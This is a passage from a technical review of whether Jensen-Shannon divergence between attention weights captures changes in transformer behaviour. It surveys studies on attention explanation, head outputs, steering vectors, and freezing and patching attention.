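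In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar point about classifiers with a single output number and raised two further objections. First, a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so attention weights chosen separately for each text may not correspond to any model. Second, an explanation is not false just because another one exists.

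They therefore trained complete alternative models, with a loss that rewarded predictions close to the original model's and attention far from it:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, D(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the new model, $b$ is the original, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss favours different attention. The loss uses KL divergence, but the results are reported as JSD. For each task, the table shows the best-performing alternative model among those with an average JSD above 0.4. Performance is measured by F1, which combines precision and recall.

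| Task | Original F1 | F1 with equal weights on all words | Alternative model's F1 | Change in prediction (total variation) | Attention JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

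Trained models can thus have very different attention and almost the same predictions. When models were trained only to match predictions ($\lambda = 0$), the average JSD was between 0.04 and 0.10 nats, so the larger values come from deliberately moving attention. Moving attention far enough did hurt predictions in the diabetes task, where raising the JSD to 0.646 reduced F1 to 0.690. For film sentences, equal attention weights did about as well as learned ones, so that task is a weak test of whether attention matters.

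In some tasks, the alternative weights were less informative about words than the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter used weights from each model to guide a simpler network that processes every word separately. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 of 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and weights from an alternative model 0.700. The results for film sentences followed the same order, but in the anaemia task the alternative weights did as well as the original ones. A plausible explanation for the poor results is that the alternative models had moved information between positions, so their weights were useful only with their own hidden states.

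Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, pointed out that a high JSD doesn't show whether attention moved from one relevant word to another, such as from "dull" to "boring" in a negative review, or from a relevant word to an irrelevant one. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate judgment about which words matter.

### Removing weights, and a test on transformers

Serrano and Smith removed attention weights instead of searching for new ones. In classifiers with five or ten classes, they set the highest weight in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest, and compared the effect with that of removing another weight at random. They also used JSD, but between output distributions rather than attention distributions. In their main models, whose last attention layer weights whole sentences, 84% to 90% of texts kept the same predicted class under both removals.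 By the formula for masked attention, removing a sentence with half the weight gives an attention JSD of 0.216 nats, so changes of that size can easily leave the predicted class unchanged.

Redundancy probably explains part of this, since several sentences may each be enough to identify a topic. The encoder can add to this redundancy by spreading information between words. When Serrano and Smith removed words one by one, the decision changed after far fewer removals in models whose encoder combined only neighbouring words than in models with a recurrent encoder, and after fewer still in models with no encoder. They tested only the last attention layer, so their results are not evidence that later attention layers compensate.

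The evidence on transformers comes from very small models. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head. They then used Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss to push attention away from the original model's, either keeping that model's parameters or training a new model from scratch.

| Task | Original accuracy | Parameters kept: JSD | Parameters kept: accuracy | New model: JSD | New model: accuracy |
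|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Baseball or hockey (20News) | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

On film reviews, at nearly the same JSD, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when the other parameters were held fixed but by only 2 points when the whole model could adapt. Meister and colleagues suggest that the new models redistributed information across their internal representations. Jain and Wallace found harmless changes to attention without any such adaptation, probably because they searched separately for each text and limited how much its prediction could change, whereas this loss allows accuracy to fall in exchange for greater divergence.

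### What carries over to language models

The equal-output argument applies directly to the heads of a large language model, and long texts leave more ways to change attention without changing the output than the film reviews did. But Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter, and Meister and colleagues all optimised for a high JSD with little change in output. Ordinary steering, editing and fine-tuning don't optimise for this, so these results show that a large change in attention can be harmless, but they don't show how often it is.

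A high JSD with stable test scores is less surprising after fine-tuning than after an edit to the attention weights alone. Fine-tuning resembles training a new model, because the values can change along with the attention weights. Overwriting only the attention weights resembles Jain and Wallace's search, and the rest of the model can adapt only through the later layers' ordinary computation.

Whether a change in attention seems harmless also depends on the output measure. A logit difference, like the output of a two-class classifier, is a single number, so many different attention rows can produce the same value. A researcher who finds a high attention JSD and an unchanged logit difference should therefore check the full output distribution before concluding that the attention change had no effect.

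The most direct check at the level of one head is to apply the new weights to the baseline value vectors and measure how much the output would move, relative to its original length:

$$R = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)\, f_j \big\rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_j f_j \big\rVert}$$

$R$ is zero in the opening example. Unlike norm weighting, $R$ accounts for the directions of the vectors as well as their lengths, and it uses only quantities that the model already computes. It does not include changes in the values themselves.

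JSD does set an upper limit on this movement. If $D_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two of the vectors $f_j$, moving a share $T$ of the weight changes the output by at most $T D_{\max}$. Since $\tfrac12 T^2 \le \mathrm{JSD}$,

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)\, f_j \Big\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JSD}}\; D_{\max}$$

If the JSD is 0.0005 nats, the new weights alone can move the head's output by at most about 3% of $D_{\max}$. This movement can be zero even when the JSD is at its maximum.

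## When attention stays similar and the function differs

Attention JSD compares the weights in two rows and ignores the value vectors that the weights multiply. A head's output can therefore change a great deal while its attention JSD stays at or near zero. Two hypothetical heads, each with two tokens and single numbers as values, show how:

| Head | Run | Weights | Values | Output | JSD from baseline (nats) |
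|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Baseline | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, −1) | 0 | – |
| A | Intervened | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| B | Baseline | (0.99, 0.01) | (0, 100) | 1 | – |
| B | Intervened | (0.97, 0.03) | (0, 100) | 3 | 0.0027 |

In head A, the two values cancel in the baseline run and add together after the intervention. The attention weights are the same in both runs, so the JSD is exactly 0. In head B, the values stay the same and 2% of the weight moves to the token that supplies the whole output. The output triples, but the JSD is only about 0.003 nats, or 0.4% of the maximum.

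Head B resembles a head with an attention sink. Removing the sink before computing the JSD would hide the change completely, because only one token would remain.

The JSD can be even smaller. Tripling a small weight $\varepsilon$ at the expense of a dominant token gives a JSD of about $0.26\,\varepsilon$, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 gives 0.00026 nats and again triples the output of a head like B. No JSD threshold above zero therefore guarantees that a head's output changed by only a small percentage. A change this small would also be masked by noise in an average over many heads, because rounding alone can plausibly produce about 0.001 nats in a head that spreads its attention.

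### Changed values

Some experiments produce the situation in head A on purpose. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) replaces the value vector at a sink and keeps all the attention weights. If the sink $s$ has weight $\alpha_{is}$ at query position $i$, the head's output changes by

$$\Delta o_i = \alpha_{is}\,(v'_s - v_s)\,W_O$$

The attention JSD in that layer is 0, but changing a value vector has the largest effect where the attention weight is largest. Suppose a sink has 90% of the weight and a value vector of almost zero length, while the other tokens' value vectors have length 1. Giving the sink a value vector of length 1 would make its contribution at least nine times as long as the other tokens' combined contribution. The paper also does the reverse, removing attention to the sink while leaving the value vectors unchanged. Comparing the two interventions shows whether an effect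 depends on attending to the sink or on the information stored there.

Most interventions change attention weights and values together, but researchers can still separate the two effects. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* does this for three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers add a concept vector at one of ten labelled tokens, or at none, and ask the model which token they changed. They then split the change in a head's output into the part due to changed values and the part due to changed attention weights.

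This analysis covered 32 middle-layer heads in each model that influence whether the model reports a change at all. Removing the value part lowered accuracy more than removing the attention part, in every model and for every group of concepts. Attention JSD would measure only the attention part, which mattered less. However, the comparison is slightly biased towards the value part, which is computed with the new attention weights and so includes any interaction between the two changes.

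By contrast, one or two heads in a later layer of each model use attention to help select which token the model names. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to another candidate, that candidate's position became the model's most frequent answer, although the effect was weaker in Gemma-3-12B. Attention JSD would therefore be more informative about these heads than about the 32 earlier ones, within the same model and task.

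Steering vectors can also act through values. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) studies vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. The researchers multiplied such a vector by the OV matrix of each affected head and added the sum of the products to the residual stream. This reproduced the vector's effect in four models, including Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, but not in three others. The result agrees with the finding that refusal steering kept most of its effect when attention weights were frozen, but it shows that how a vector acts depends on the model.

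### Changes outside the attention heads

Editing an MLP can change a model's function without changing any head's attention. If the edit is to the MLP in the last layer, attention JSD on a fixed text is exactly 0 for every head because no attention block comes after it, even if the edit reverses the model's answer. An edit to an earlier MLP can alter attention in later layers, but even when the JSD there is small, the edit's direct effect on the output can be large.

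In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. In the last third of the layers, they replaced what each layer's attention block and MLP together add to the residual stream with a running average that includes the contributions of earlier layers in that third. This raised the average success rate on simulated tasks from 41.0% to 46.3% in one model and from 30.3% to 36.0% in another. The method does not modify the attention maps directly. For a given input, the attention rows in the first changed layer therefore stay exactly the same, and those in the layers after it can change only because those layers receive different inputs.

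A measure based on hidden states did detect the intervention. Zhao and colleagues masked the object that the robot had to handle and measured how far each layer's hidden state moved relative to its norm. In the unmodified model, this sensitivity to the object fell in the late layers, and their method raised it there. They also tested a method that identifies distracting image tokens and removes them from the attention weights. With that method, the two success rates were 40.0% and 34.3%, so in these tests changing the attended tokens helped less than changing the layers' contributions.

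### Heads that attend alike and write different things

Two heads can attend to the same token and have opposite effects. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, and "negative name mover" heads, which also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

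Ablating a head's output leaves that head's attention row unchanged, so its own attention JSD is 0 whether it is a name mover or a negative name mover. The ablation's direct effect on the prediction, however, has opposite signs in the two cases. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) distinguished the two types by their parameters, classifying all three main name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them.

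Attention can also change in heads where the researcher did not intervene. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from a different set of prompts. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with differences in weight of only 0.08 and 0.0006. Ablating the name movers' outputs could thus give a JSD of 0 in the ablated heads and a clearly nonzero JSD in the negative heads, so the heads with high attention JSD are not necessarily the ones the researcher changed.

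Heads that write in opposite directions sometimes attend to different tokens. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a negative head in GPT-2 medium attends to the repeated name ("John" in the example) and lowers its logit, which helps the model.

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) searched current models for the heads that find information in a long text when the answer requires more than copying. For instance, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki", a character the text connects with the tower. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another gives it a weight of only 0.08 and adds 1.3.

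Their method, LOCOS, ranks heads by what they write:

1. For each token $j$ in the text, compute its contribution to the logit of the correct answer token $y$, which is $\phi_j = \alpha_j\,(f_j \cdot u_y)$. Here $f_j = v_j W_O$ is what the head would write if token $j$ had all the attention, and $u_y$ is the vector that the model's final step uses to compute the logit of $y$.
2. Add up the contributions from the passage that contains the answer.
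3. Subtract the contributions from the rest of the text, scaled to the same length.
4. Average the result over answer tokens and test questions.

Gema and colleagues then ablated the highest-ranked heads and measured ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads reduced ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000. The best earlier method selects heads by whether they attend to the token the model then generates, and ablating the 50 heads it chose reduced the score to 0.292. Ablating random heads made little difference.

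The earlier method differs from LOCOS in more than its use of attention, so that comparison overstates the value of including the OV circuit. A fairer control keeps the whole LOCOS procedure but replaces $\phi_j$ with the attention weight $\alpha_j$:

| Model and number of heads ablated | ROUGE-L, heads ranked by LOCOS | ROUGE-L, heads ranked by attention alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
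| Qwen3-32B, 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B, 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

A lower score means the ranking found more important heads. LOCOS did better in three of the six models tested, about equally well in two, and worse in Gemma-3-27B when the researchers ablated 20 or more heads. Attention alone is therefore a useful but less reliable guide to which heads matter.

LOCOS selects heads that raise the correct answer's logit, so ablating them might hurt performance for that reason alone. To test this, Gema and colleagues ablated other heads that also contribute strongly to the answer, but mainly from outside the relevant passage. Performance stayed close to the baseline. Ablating the top LOCOS heads left arithmetic and recall of memorised facts nearly intact, which suggests that these heads are specific to finding information in the text.

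The form of the ablation matters for attention JSD. Gema and colleagues disabled heads by replacing each one's query with its average over other examples, which changed where the heads attended. Disabling 50 heads this way in the same model could eliminate correct answers or have almost no effect, depending on which heads they chose. They did not measure JSD, so the attention changes may have differed in size. But averaging JSD over heads gives a change in a crucial retrieval head the same weight as a change in an irrelevant head.

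### Independently trained BERT models

In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their random training seed. For pairs of models, they trained an invertible network to map one model's activations onto the other's, then measured the remaining L2 (straight-line) distance.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, deepest layers | up to about 0.06 | up to 0.12 |
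| Attention weights | 0.0002 to 0.0004 | mostly 0.0002 to 0.0004 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that the way hidden states interact is far more stable than the hidden states themselves. But distances for attention weights and hidden states are on different scales. The weights in a row of 100 tokens average 0.01, so even large relative differences between them can give a small L2 distance. Comparing each distance with its own earlier value is more informative, because the scale stays the same. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the largest distance between hidden states and left the distance between attention weights about the same.

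Even this is weak evidence about attention JSD. The distances are measured after a learned mapping, which can remove real differences between two models. The paper also describes its "attention weights" as weight matrices in the attention layers, so it is unclear whether they are attention rows or trained parameters. Hao and colleagues did measure JSD between BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds, and found that attention diverged in the last layers. They also found that fine-tuning changed what BERT's middle layers computed while barely changing where they attended, which better supports the idea that function can change while attention stays similar.

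### Measures that include the values

The most direct addition to attention JSD is the distance between a head's outputs in the two runs. The table applies several measures to heads A and B:

| Measure | Head A (values change) | Head B (weight moves) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention JSD | 0 | 0.0027 nats |
| JSD of norm-weighted attention | 0 | 0 |
| Distance between outputs | 1 | 2 |
| Part of that distance due to weights | 0 | 2 |
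| Part due to values | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of outputs | undefined | 1 (no change) |

Norm-weighted attention misses both changes. Reversing a value vector doesn't alter its length, and rescaling the contributions hides the tripled total in head B. Cosine similarity misses the change in head B because the output keeps its direction, and it is undefined for head A because the baseline output is zero. Any distance expressed as a fraction of the baseline output is also undefined for head A. Reporting the absolute distance as well avoids both problems.

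Head outputs take up less space than attention rows when the text is long. For LLaMA-7B on a 1,000-token prompt, they take about 0.5 gigabytes per run at 32-bit precision, compared with 4 for the attention patterns. Fast attention implementations already compute head outputs, so the researcher doesn't need the slower eager code to collect them. Splitting the distance into parts due to weights and values still requires the attention rows.

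In *AnchorKV*, Khalaf, Shamshoum and colleagues (2026) used head outputs, which reflect errors in both keys and values, to test a method for compressing the two. Attention JSD would cover only the errors in the keys. They computed the cosine similarity between each head's outputs with the full cache and with one compressed 20-fold. On a retrieval task in Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was below 0.9 for 0.2% of head-sample pairs, compared with 8.4% for the best method that discards tokens. On a task that draws on words throughout the text, the figures were 0.3% and 24%.

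The method also stores some tokens more precisely than others. Ranking tokens by attention weight alone preserved less accuracy than ranking them by an estimate of their effect on the head's output that also accounts for the size of the storage error. The difference was largest at the highest compression.

A large change in a head's output may not affect the answer. Projecting the output onto answer tokens, as LOCOS does, measures the part that directly raises or lowers a chosen logit. For an intervention, the researcher can compute $\sum_j \phi_j$ in both runs and subtract. This takes one forward pass per run, but it requires a known answer and covers only the direct path from the head to the logits, so it misses effects that pass through a later MLP.

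Activation patching does include such indirect effects, but it takes about 100 times as much computation as LOCOS because it needs a separate run for every head. Gema and colleagues tried both methods on two models, and the methods' top ten heads had only two in common on one model and three on the other. This may be partly because patching one head at a time underestimates the importance of heads whose work other heads can take over.

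A broader measure follows the change into later layers. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation vector as a small number of active "features" from a large set. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ in one set of activations and $q_i$ in another, the divergence is

$$J = \sum_i \Big[ h_b\!\big(\tfrac{p_i+q_i}{2}\big) - \tfrac12 h_b(p_i) - \tfrac12 h_b(q_i) \Big]$$

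where $h_b(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Each term is a true JSD between two yes-or-no distributions, but the sum over features can far exceed ln 2. Morise's autoencoder for layer 16 had 65,536 features.

Morise fed Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct a fixed text and added a steering vector at layer 16 for a single token, then compared the active features at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 with those typical of a target kind of text. As the steering strength varied, the divergence between the two sets of features followed a roughly parabolic curve at every layer and was lowest at a similar strength. The steering had therefore changed what the later layers represented in an orderly way, which attention JSD could not establish. Comparing the features of the steered and unsteered runs would instead measure change from the baseline.

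This measure takes a lot of compute because it needs a separate autoencoder for each layer. Morise trained the one for layer 16 on 77 million activation vectors. Each autoencoder has its own features, so values from different layers are not comparable. The measure also counts only whether a feature is active, so it does not detect changes in how strongly a feature is active. Because it uses probabilities over a whole set of texts, opposite changes can cancel. For example, a feature that is active only on one half of the texts before the intervention and only on the other half afterwards contributes nothing.

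### Interpreting a value near zero

If the attention JSD is exactly zero in every head and at every position, the intervention did not change any attention row. Any effect it had must then have passed through the values, the MLPs or the final step that computes the logits.

A JSD near zero means that little attention weight moved, because $\tfrac12 T^2 \le \mathrm{JSD}$, where $T$ is the share of weight that moved. A JSD of 0.0001 nats limits that share to at most 1.4%, and head B's JSD of 0.0027 nats limits it to at most 7.3%. But moving 7.3% of the weight in head B could change the output by up to 7.3, compared with a baseline output of 1.

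The average divergence across heads can also be near zero when a few heads change a lot, and those few could include every head that a task depends on.

A low average JSD means that, on the texts tested, most heads distributed their attention in nearly the same proportions as before. To show that the heads still function the same way, a researcher also needs to compare their outputs. Unless the JSD is exactly zero, the researcher needs a causal test to rule out the change in attention as the cause of a change in behaviour.

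## Testing whether the attention change carries the effect

When an intervention changes both attention and behaviour, the attention change may be only a by-product. A researcher can test this by combining the attention weights of one run with everything else from the other. Freezing applies the intervention but keeps the attention weights from the run without it, to test whether the effect needs the attention change. In pattern patching, the researcher inserts the changed attention weights into the run without the intervention, to test whether they are enough to produce the effect.

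### The two tests

To freeze attention, the researcher

1. runs the baseline model on a text and stores its attention weights;
2. runs the intervened model on the same tokens, but replaces the weights that each head computes with the stored ones;
3. measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears.

To patch patterns, the researcher

1. runs the intervened model on the text and stores its attention weights;
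2. runs the baseline model on the same tokens with the stored weights in place of its own;
3. measures how much of the intervention's effect appears.

Freezing keeps the attention weights at baseline, but the head values, MLP outputs and residual stream can still change. Pattern patching runs the model without the intervention. The values in the first patched layer are the same as in the baseline run, but its heads produce different outputs, so everything in later layers can change. If the researcher patches only some heads, later heads outside that set also compute new attention weights. Either result therefore applies only to the heads, layers and positions tested.

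When the model writes its own text, the stored attention weights have to cover each new token. For each one, Cheng and colleagues ran the unsteered model on the text so far, inserted its attention weights into a steered run on the same text, and then chose the token. This removes steering's effect on attention for a given text, but not the influence of words the steered model has already written, because both runs receive them.

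Let $Y$ be an outcome such as a logit difference or the share of correct answers, with $Y_0$ in the baseline run and $Y_1$ in the intervened run. As shares of the full effect, the two results are

$$\text{loss from freezing} = \frac{Y_1 - Y_{\text{freeze}}}{Y_1 - Y_0}, \qquad \text{gain from patching} = \frac{Y_{\text{patch}} - Y_0}{Y_1 - Y_0}$$

### Why the tests can disagree

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, and an intervention changes its attention weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The intervention also changes what each token would contribute to a logit difference, from (0, 0) to (0, 10).

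| Weights | Contributions | Head adds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0 |
| Baseline (frozen) | Intervened | 1 |
| Intervened (patched) | Baseline | 0 |
| Intervened | Intervened | 9 |

Freezing removes 89% of the effect but patching reproduces none of it, because the intervention puts new information on the second token and the head has to attend to that token to use it. If either the new weights or the new values alone would be enough to change the answer, freezing removes none of the effect and patching reproduces all of it.

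For one head, the gap between the two results, before dividing by the full effect, is

$$\sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)(c'_j - c_j)$$

which is 8 in the example. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call such a gap an interaction effect and prove that it separates the two kinds of test for any component of a transformer. They patched head outputs between pairs of prompts and ranked the heads by each test. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. In GPT-2 medium, on a task about which of two people receives an object, the correlation was as low as 0.15.

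They also show that the interaction can grow with the distance between the two runs' activations, and that it vanishes if the later computation is linear over that range. This linearity condition fails for attention weights because the head multiplies them by the values. There is therefore a strong reason to run both tests when an intervention changes both weights and values a lot.

### Steering that survives frozen attention

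Cheng and colleagues froze the attention weights of every head in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They steered each model towards and away from refusal, and steering succeeded in 90.5% of cases on average. The table shows how much the success rate fell when they removed different parts of the steering vector's influence.

| What they removed | Average fall in success (percentage points) |
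|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.83 |
| All changes to values | 64.00 |
| The vector's direct contribution to the values | 47.00 |
| The vector's direct contribution to the MLP inputs | 45.17 |

Freezing the attention weights reduced the effect by 3 to 15 points across all models and both directions of steering, while freezing the values reduced it by 47 to 96. Each test set had 100 prompts, so the smallest reductions amount to only a few answers. The reductions from freezing the values and from removing the direct MLP contribution add up to 109 points, more than the whole effect, so these two routes must depend on each other.

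The attention weights matter little here partly because of simple arithmetic. If steering adds the same vector $u$ to every token's value, then

$$\sum_j \alpha_j (v_j + u) = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j + u$$

because the weights sum to 1. The head passes on $u$ in full wherever it attends. In a real model this is only approximately true, because of the normalisation step before the attention block.

Cheng and colleagues tested one concept at one layer per model. They did not report attention JSD, so attention may have hardly changed, or it may have changed a lot without mattering. They also did not patch the attention weights from a steered run into an unsteered one, so the attention change could still produce some refusal by itself, despite the small loss from freezing.

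The location of an intervention can be enough to tell whether a change in attention carries its effect. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added after the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. No attention block follows that point, so the attention JSD on a fixed text is exactly zero. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain.

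A vector added one layer earlier passes through one more attention block. When Sinii and colleagues added it after that block instead, Qwen kept over half of the gain. Adding it only to the queries or keys of any single head had little effect, but adding it to the values of one head restored the full gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector after the attention block kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. Several heads may have worked together. However, a new vector trained directly after the attention block did as well as the original, so the attention change was probably not essential in either model.

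Query steering is the opposite case, because Luo and colleagues showed that it can act only by redistributing attention. For interventions between these extremes, location alone does not determine whether the attention change carries the effect. ROME, for example, edits only an MLP, yet restoring the original attention weights removed much of the resulting error.

### Steering that works through attention

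Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found a case where attention patterns reproduce almost the whole effect. They studied Ouro-2.6B, a looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times. The model received ten sentences in shuffled order, such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", and had to name the person holding the letter after eight steps. Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned it on requests of up to four steps, and without steering it failed every eight-step request.

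They steered the model with a trained linear map that altered every token's hidden state before the second, third and fourth loops. They then swapped attention patterns between steered and unsteered runs in 16 selected heads in the fourth loop.

| Run | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 |
| Steered | 251 |
| Unsteered, with steered patterns | 248 |
| Steered, with unsteered patterns | 0 |
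| Unsteered, with steered values only | 0 |
| Unsteered, with steered patterns in 16 other heads | 0 |
| Unsteered, with patterns from an unrelated set of sentences | 0 |

The unsteered run evidently already held the right name in its values, but the selected heads did not attend to it. In this task, the change in attention was enough to produce almost all of the effect. The steered run with unsteered patterns also suggests that the change was necessary, but its score of zero could mean either that the model returned to its unsteered answers or that the mismatch broke its computation. Freezing 16 other heads in the steered run would help distinguish these explanations.

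The same method worked only partly in three small transformers that Wu and colleagues trained to follow paths through graphs. The map was meant to make each model advance one step. Patching attention patterns from the steered run into the unsteered run raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, and patching unsteered patterns into the steered run lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. The gain is 37% of steering's full effect, and the loss is 52%. These figures may understate the role of attention, because the patch covered only the second of each model's two layers, and only the position where the model gives its answer.

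Another test on the graph models gives clearer evidence that attention selects the answer. Wu and colleagues trained one map to advance one step and another to advance two, then swapped the second-layer attention patterns between the two runs at every position. Two-step answers in the one-step run rose from 0.1% to 65.9%, and one-step answers in the two-step run rose from 0.5% to 78.5%. A patch that only disrupted the model would not produce the other map's answer so often. But they chose these three models because the models' intermediate predictions already showed both kinds of step, so the results may not hold for other models trained the same way.

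Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with refusal. To follow the letter, the model has to find one name among ten sentences, and attending to the wrong sentence gives the wrong person. A push towards refusal can be the same at every token, so it matters less which tokens the heads attend to. Unlike a steering vector, the linear map can also change different tokens in different ways.

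### Which heads matter

Forcing attention directly can test whether a change in attention is enough to change behaviour, without needing a steered run to copy from. Gandikota and Bau (2026) did this in *Gaze Heads* with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They gave it six-panel comic strips and looked for heads whose attention followed the panel named in the question. They scored each head by its average attention weight on panel $k$ when the question was about panel $k$, and selected the 100 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152.

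They then forced these heads to put all their image attention on one panel, without changing their attention to text, and asked what the main event in the strip was. The answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. Forcing only the top five heads gave 36%, and forcing random heads gave 14.6%. Forcing all 1,152 heads left the model unable to write and gave 0.9%.

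Random heads are a weak control, because a head that hardly attends to the image has little image attention to move. Gandikota and Bau's comparison with two earlier selection methods is more informative. Those methods use a single run and choose heads by how much they attend to the image or how narrowly they focus on it. Forcing those heads worked better than chance but less well than forcing the gaze heads, so the change in a head's attention between questions was a better guide to which heads to force than either single-run measure.

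The result also depends on the model. The same procedure reached between 60% and 73% in six other models, but only 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5, 35.3% in LLaVA-NeXT and 8.3% in Bunny-3B. In those three, the image encoder stayed fixed while the language model learned to use images, which Gandikota and Bau suggest as a possible reason for the lower results.

A small set of heads can also account for much of a training effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning. In the mode without reasoning, the prompt ends with an empty reasoning block of four tokens. Reinforcement learning in this mode made the models better at mathematics and moved their activations closer to those in the reasoning mode.

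Zhu and colleagues inserted the output of one head from the trained model into the original model, on the same text. The most influential head produced 44% of the activation shift in the 8-billion-parameter model, 37% in the 4-billion one and 54% in the 1.7-billion one. In each model, the three most influential heads were also among the 5% that attended most to the empty block. Blocking attention to the empty block in that 5% of heads moved the original 8-billion-parameter model 78% of the way towards the reasoning mode, measured along the line between the two modes, compared with 3% when attention was blocked in random heads.

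These experiments show where the training effect passes through the model, but not whether it depends on changed attention weights. A head's output combines weights and values, so copying it transfers changes in both. Wu and colleagues showed this with pairs of texts in which the same person passes the letter to different people. Copying a head's output from the first text into the second transferred the first text's answer in 93.8% of cases. When they copied only the head's attention pattern, the model retrieved the name at the matching place in the second text in 71.1% of cases. Copying only the attention patterns of Zhu and colleagues' heads would show how much of the shift comes from attention.

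### Combinations the model never produces

Both tests combine weights from one run with values from another, and the model might never produce that combination itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a circle to illustrate the problem. Suppose all of a model's normal states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, because the patch can then produce the expected answer through that pathway.

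Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect when an intervention succeeds through a pathway that is normally inactive. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, which stayed inactive on all the normal test prompts, and then replaced or altered the models' internal states. Two common measures of distance from normal activations did not identify the successes that relied on a planted pathway. On a task about pronouns, the activations in those successes tended to be closer to normal than the activations in genuine successes. Liu and Chen altered the residual stream, not attention weights, but their result suggests that a low attention JSD at the patched heads should not be treated as evidence that a patch is safe.

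Their own test restricts later neurons to the range of values they take in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect remains. It worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when they barred the intervention from using the directions that normally determine the answer. Ordinary patches may therefore rarely succeed by a route the model doesn't normally use, although the test can miss some cases.

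A researcher can test whether any unusual attention pattern would have the same effect by patching in attention weights from an unrelated text, as Wu and colleagues did. The researcher should also read the output after freezing the attention weights, because a return to the baseline answer supports a role for attention, while incoherent text does not.

### Choosing heads from a map of attention JSD

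With more than a thousand heads, testing every combination is impossible, and a map with one JSD value per head can suggest where to start. None of these studies chose heads this way. Gandikota and Bau's result gives some support for the idea, since they selected heads by how their attention changed, but their score used the correct panel and JSD has no such target. One possible procedure is as follows:

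1. On one set of texts, compute each head's JSD under the intervention and under a control with the same output divergence. Rank the heads by the difference.
2. Freeze and patch the highest-ranked heads as a group, starting with a few and adding more.
3. Repeat both tests with equally many low-ranked heads from the same layers.
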